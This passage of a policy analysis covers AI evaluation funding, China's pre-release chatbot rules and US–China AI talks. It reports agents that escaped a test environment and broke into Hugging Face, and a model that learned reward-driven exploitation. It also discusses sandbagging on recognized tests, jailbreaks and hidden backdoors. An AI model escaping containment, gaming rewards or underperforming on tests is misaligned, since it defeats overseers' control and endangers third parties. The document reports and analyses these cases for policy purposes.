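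Without tests, though, officials may lose more time to surprises. According to IFP, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power stations and water systems, still couldn't use the model. Earlier warnings might have prevented some of this. But the scramble happened even though CAISI already existed, which IFP attributes to the center's lack of resources.

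### Who else could run the tests

If someone else could do CAISI's work as well, the government could save its share of the cost. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 offers one alternative. Trump signed it with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes the four layers of checks in the two-page document:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended hacking.
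- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The outside auditor's job only partly overlaps with CAISI's. An auditor would not need to run a Chinese model to confirm that Google tests each of its own models for biological risks and acts on the results. No Chinese company signed the accord, so it gives Washington no new information about China.

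An auditor is also less independent when the company it audits chooses and pays it, because the auditor then has a reason not to upset its client. This is a familiar problem in financial accounting. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether the companies carry out the accord, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Daws reported that Jay Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organization. It would be less dependent on any one company, and it could charge its members fees and pay its testers more than the federal scale allows. But it would still belong to the industry, and a body funded by Google and OpenAI would have an interest in declaring DeepSeek's models unsafe.

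The table gives a rough comparison of the possible testers.

| Tester | Access to secrets | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Unreleased American models and some classified work | Separate from the companies, but part of the administration | One to three weeks in its published cases |
| The developer | Everything about its own model | None | Fastest, since it can test during training |
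| Outside auditor | What the company agrees to show | Depends on who chooses and pays | No record yet |
| Self-regulatory organization | What its members agree to show | Separate from each company, but not from the industry | Does not exist yet |
| Independent evaluators | Mostly released models | Usually good, though some rely on companies for access | Often quick for released models |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign secrets and classified tests | Separate from the companies, but part of the government | Could be fast, but few people see the results |
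| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear secrets | Separate from the companies, but part of the government | Depends on the specialists available |

Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI are the center's strongest competitors in measuring released Chinese models. If the center did nothing else, the United States would lose little by closing it.

Private organizations cannot easily replace the classified work, such as checking a model's answers about nuclear weapons. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests in such fields with other agencies, so CAISI would need to hire fewer specialists. IFP also suggests that agencies could buy tests from CAISI. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, has provisions on shared government test facilities and reimbursement between agencies.

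Moving all the evaluation work to the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department would end the public reports, and a Brazilian ministry would be even less likely to trust a security score from the NSA than one from NIST.

Moving evaluation from CAISI to companies would save taxpayers $10 million, but it might leave the American AI industry with fewer people to build models. Someone would still have to write the tests, run them and read the results. If OpenAI did this with its own staff, it would use engineers who could easily move to building models, whereas many of CAISI's employees would never have worked at OpenAI. Private auditors would hire from the same small group of experts, at higher salaries.

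Reducing duplication inside the government would be a better way to save money. In July 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a NIST service that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. IFP also notes that much of CAISI's work now overlaps with the AI program of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and proposes moving some of NIST's existing research money to CAISI. That would avoid a new appropriation but leave less money for other NIST scientists.

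### One office with many companies' secrets

A government center that tests models from several companies may know which jailbreaks still work, what unreleased models can do, and how each company's filters decide what to block. It also has private test questions, which a Chinese developer could use to inflate its scores. Spies might prefer to break into the center rather than into each company separately.

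Supporters can reply that testers don't need to hold the model's parameters, which are the most valuable secret. Without the parameters, someone who broke into CAISI could learn how to attack a model but could not copy it. The theft would still be serious, because a list of working jailbreaks is useful until the developer has blocked them all.

Dividing the work among private auditors would not obviously reduce the risk. Suppose six companies each hire a different auditor, and each auditor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is about 26%, though a typical breach would expose only one company. If one office with the same 5% risk holds all six companies' secrets, a breach is much less likely but exposes all six. The expected number of exposed companies is 0.3 a year in both cases.

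The choice then also depends on how well the secrets are protected and how useful they would be to an attacker when held together, which the example leaves out. One office may be better protected than six auditing firms, particularly if it keeps the most sensitive results on classified networks. But someone who could compare six companies' filters might find a weakness they all share and use it before any of them noticed.

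The center has been losing staff and leaders, which is a security risk because people who leave take knowledge with them. Each new group of officials who receive the results could also leak them. The center could limit the damage from a leak by deleting working attacks once a developer has fixed the flaw and by keeping each company's results separate. Obernolte's draft calls for a report on the security of model parameters and data centers, which would cover security at the companies.

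### Too small to matter

Many of CAISI's supporters think the government spends too little on it. ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies that UK AISI gets about $80 million a year. At IFP's figure for the cost per technical employee, that would pay for about 230 people, compared with CAISI's 28, and for even more at lower British salaries. IFP calculates that CAISI would get $850 million if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

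Britain's spending shows that a much larger testing office would still be cheap by the standards of the AI industry, though it doesn't show how much the United States should spend. The United States also gets some benefit from Britain's work for free, since UK AISI publishes its results and worked with CAISI on Kimi K3.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic tests and standards, and $84 million for its full mandate, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. IFP based these figures partly on conversations with members of leading evaluation organizations, who are well placed to know what tests cost but tend to think testing deserves more money. The administration requested $27 million, close to the lower estimate. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which members of Congress sent to the appropriations committees, called funding for NIST's AI testing critical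 to keeping the American edge.

The larger budget would not fund many public reports. With the increase, NIST aims to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 by 2029. Without it, the target is four in 2027, rising to five by 2029. Neil Chilson counted six new models in three months. At that rate, there would be 24 a year, and eight reports would cover a third of them. The targets exclude unpublished tests, which seem to make up most of the center's work.

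The center's low cost is a weaker defense if the center is too small, as critics complain. If $10 million buys too few tests to change any decision, the country gains nothing from spending it. More money would help if the center has too few testers, as may have been the case during the weekend after the Fable 5 ban, but not if officials already have the results and ignore them.

The White House's interest in the center could make officials listen to it more. ABC News reported that the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding, while critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. ABC News also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, although the center had assessed GLM-5.3 in September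 and NIST published the draft guidelines on uplift in November. Unpublished findings can be useful to White House officials but not to a bank choosing between an American and a Chinese model.

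## China's own testing, and agreements between the two countries

A Chinese company needs its government's approval to open a chatbot to the public at home, while an American company can decline to take part in CAISI's tests. Opponents of an American testing office usually assume that Chinese developers face no comparable burden, which overlooks this approval requirement. However, the Chinese review mostly covers content, and it may not apply to the releases that compete with American models abroad.

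### What China requires before a launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. They require any service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot, to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

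The developer does much of the testing itself or hires a firm to do it. China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed instructions in February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard. They list 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and going on to discrimination, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. The 2024 version required these checks, among others:

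- The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and tries at least 300. The model must refuse 95% or more.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and tries at least 300. The model may refuse no more than 5%.
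- People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data. At least 96% must be acceptable.

The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing the tests by making the model refuse to discuss China at all. The developer submits its results to the provincial branch of the CAC, which reviews them before the national office decides. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services.

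A model that is very good at hacking could pass all these checks. Under the 2024 instructions, developers were to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological weapons, but the instructions included no pass mark for any of these. DeepSeek's chatbot was open to the Chinese public in 2025, the same year DeepSeek's models did badly on CAISI's jailbreak tests.

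The Interim Measures also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in China. A company can train a model, use it internally and sell access abroad without registering it. It is less clear how the rules apply to a developer that posts a model's parameters on a foreign website, since a file of parameters is not obviously a service. The claim that Chinese developers face no comparable burden is therefore wrong for chatbots offered to the public in China, but it may be roughly right for models downloaded abroad. That could change if China adopts the limits on exporting advanced models that it proposed in October 2026.

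### Who tests models in China

The CAC has the legal power, but much of the expertise is in other institutions. The table compares four Chinese bodies with CAISSI.

| Body | What it does | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Reviews developers' assessments and registers public services | Can refuse registration or order a service offline |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Runs safety benchmarks as a research institute under the industry ministry | None of its own |
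| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Builds models and tests them for severe risks, with state backing | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Connects Chinese institutions that work on AI safety and represents them abroad | None |
| CAISSI | Tests American and Chinese models and writes guidelines | None |

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute. Its founders presented it in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit. This coalition includes Tsinghua University and two of the other institutions in the table, the academy and the Shanghai laboratory. It gives foreign testers a point of contact, but it cannot commit the Chinese government to anything.

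Some of its members do test for the dangers that CAISSI studies. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and other dangers. It concluded that no model had crossed its "red lines". The laboratory also develops models, so it is less independent of the industry than CAISSI.

Both countries keep their testing expertise and their power to stop a release in different offices. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down Fable 5, apparently without relying much on CAISI's tests. China is stricter about ordinary launches, since a public service needs approval in advance, but the approving regulator mainly reviews content.

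### Z.ai's two-week delay

Axios reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. But neither Axios nor *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports which attacks the partners tried or what result would have made Z.ai wait longer.

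The 14-day delay was a real concession in a market where developers release new models every few weeks. It matched the length of review that some American industry officials wanted in May. It also gave defenders a little time to fix flaws. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and a volunteer maintainer could fix a flaw in two weeks if Z.ai reported it early enough.

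But Z.ai had partly created the danger itself. Axios reported that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to DeepLearning.AI, the model became better at exploiting them than Z.ai had intended, because it learned to do whatever earned rewards in training.

The restrictions were also temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, whereas Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the parameters were public. While Z.ai was still withholding the full model's parameters, it released those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

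Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned on August 17 that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai and had its own safety failure weeks earlier, when agents it was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

Later tests mostly support the skeptics. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques, so any protections Z.ai added during the delay were not very effective. The delay may still have helped people who fixed their software in time. But Z.ai's figure is for flaws its models found, and there is no public count of how many were fixed before the release.

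Z.ai's decision is further evidence that Chinese developers also sometimes slow down for security. It is a single case, though, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot is required to do the same next time.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The two governments had discussed the risks of AI before Trump returned to office. Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, talked about them near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials from both countries met to discuss them in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

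The subject came up again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish a safety protocol, and that the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

In September, Chinese and US officials met in the United States for what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. The seventh is a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a communication channel for AI incidents.

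*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments describing the agreement in slightly different words. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term. China's published list uses "AI" throughout.

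By China's count, officials have held at least one session of the new talks, in September. It is unclear whether they held a separate session in November. Beijing Daily reported that on October 8 Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, would not give a date and referred the question to another department. Bessent said in November that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, which took place on November 19, would advance the dialogue. On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?"; Abiri, 2026) still described the exchange as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since.

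The clearest result so far concerns military AI. After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

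Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November AI dialogue discuss?") that negotiators had run out of time in September and left the details for November. It called for the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and what happens to a country that fails to report. It also called for more countries to be involved.

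The two countries continue to disagree about that last request. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bilateral talks are one of the few formats that both countries accept.

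### What tests could contribute

Governments could use evaluation to support an agreement by sharing test methods, warning each other about dangerous models, or verifying that both keep to a limit. Sharing methods requires the least trust. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

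If both governments wanted to know whether a model helps an untrained person grow a dangerous virus, they could agree on how many people to test and what counts as success. Each country would then test its own models and keep the results to itself. They could share some methods without an agreement, because CAISI has already published draft guidelines on measuring uplift (how much a model helps someone do a task), and Chinese laboratories can read them.

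Abiri wants the talks to go beyond a common method and set common requirements for what developers must do before releasing a system. That is harder for the United States to promise because its pre-release tests are voluntary. It is also harder for China than its strict rules suggest, because those rules barely cover hacking or biology.

A warning can be useful even when the two governments disagree about rules. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials would have had to guess whether the American government had sent them. With an incident channel, an American official could have explained that a test had gone wrong and listed the internet addresses to block. A testing office could have added an estimate of the agents' capabilities to help the hospital decide how much of its network to shut down.

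But the American official would have to admit an embarrassing failure and perhaps reveal something about an unreleased model. The Chinese official might also not believe the explanation, because a government that had attacked deliberately could use the same excuse. It would help if the American official gave details that the Chinese side could check, such as when the attack would stop.

### Why tests of released models can't verify a training limit

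Verifying a limit is much harder. Suppose the two countries agree not to train models above a certain level of hacking ability. CAISI could test every new Chinese open-weight model and find them all below the limit, but a developer could still have a stronger, unreleased model on its own servers.

An invented example shows how little the tests would reveal. American officials think there is a 30% chance that a Chinese laboratory is secretly breaking the agreement. If it is, there is a 95% chance that it keeps the forbidden model private. The tests will then find nothing in 0.3 × 0.95 = 28.5% of cases because the laboratory is hiding its model, and in 70% of cases because there is no forbidden model. After a clean result, the chance of cheating is

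0.285 / (0.285 + 0.70) ≈ 29%.

The officials began at 30%, so they have learned almost nothing from the tests. A released model that exceeded the limit would prove a violation, but anyone violating the limit has strong reason not to release such a model.

A developer could also publish a deliberately weakened version of its best model, or train a model to do badly on tests it recognizes. Even from an honest release, evaluators learn little about the developer's current capabilities, because it may have begun training the successor months earlier.

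Verifying a limit on AI training would require inspections, which nuclear treaties also relied on. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. For AI, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check whether the developer's account of the training would have produced those snapshots. The scheme fails if a developer has chips that nobody has counted, which is a serious problem because Chinese companies have been renting American chips through data centers in other countries.

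Under such a treaty, evaluators would still have to test any undeclared model that inspectors found, to see whether it broke the limit. CAISI could do that, but only after someone else had found the model and obtained access to it.

Tests work much better for checking limits on release. If both countries agreed that developers must hold back the parameters of a strong hacking model for two months after launch, outsiders could see when the model went on sale and when the parameters appeared, as they could with Z.ai's two-week delay. They could then download the model and test whether it was good enough at hacking for the rule to cover it.

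Testing models cannot verify compliance with the agreement on military AI. The same model can recommend a target to an officer or fire at the target without an officer's involvement, and no test of the model can show how an army uses it.

### Whether to work with China on testing

About a week after Xi's visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At the summit, Trump had agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. These positions can be reconciled, because an alert channel does not slow any American company down, while joint safety rules might.

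The administration has continued to prepare for some cooperation. Bessent's remark about exchanging test methods came more than a month after Trump's rejection. After Shenzhen, Bessent also said keeping the American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Xi told Trump the two countries should coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

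The United States has good reasons to keep some test methods from China. A developer who knew how testers look for backdoors could plant one where they wouldn't find it. Chinese developers who had the private test questions could train their models on the answers. Techniques for improving a model's performance during testing could also make Chinese models more useful, since a special prompt alone made a noticeable difference to GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. Because American security agencies have accused six Chinese developers of copying from American models, officials can reasonably expect Chinese companies to exploit whatever they are given.

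Refusing to share anything also has a downside. Suppose that sharing a safety test loses a country 1 point, because its rival learns something, and gains the rival 3 points. Each country gains 2 points if both share and nothing if neither does. But whatever the other country does, each is 1 point better off keeping its own test secret, so both refuse and miss out on the 2 points. Regular meetings can help, because a country that stops sharing can expect the other to stop too.

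For some dangers, the United States should share its tests even if China gives nothing back. If someone uses a Chinese chatbot to help start an epidemic, Americans will catch the disease too. Suppose better Chinese safeguards against this are worth 2 points to the United States. Sharing the test then loses 1 point and gains 2, whether or not China reciprocates. The benefit is smaller for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards, but the test results could still lead a developer not to publish the parameters.

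Agent hijacking is different because it mainly harms customers of the weaker product. If CAISSI showed Z.ai how to make its models harder to hijack, hospitals and banks that use GLM would be safer, but American companies would lose a selling point. The United States could therefore share its methods for testing biological risks but keep secret the attacks it uses to test for hijacking. It could also share its methods for testing loss of control, since an agent that escapes from a laboratory in Beijing could break into a company in Chicago.
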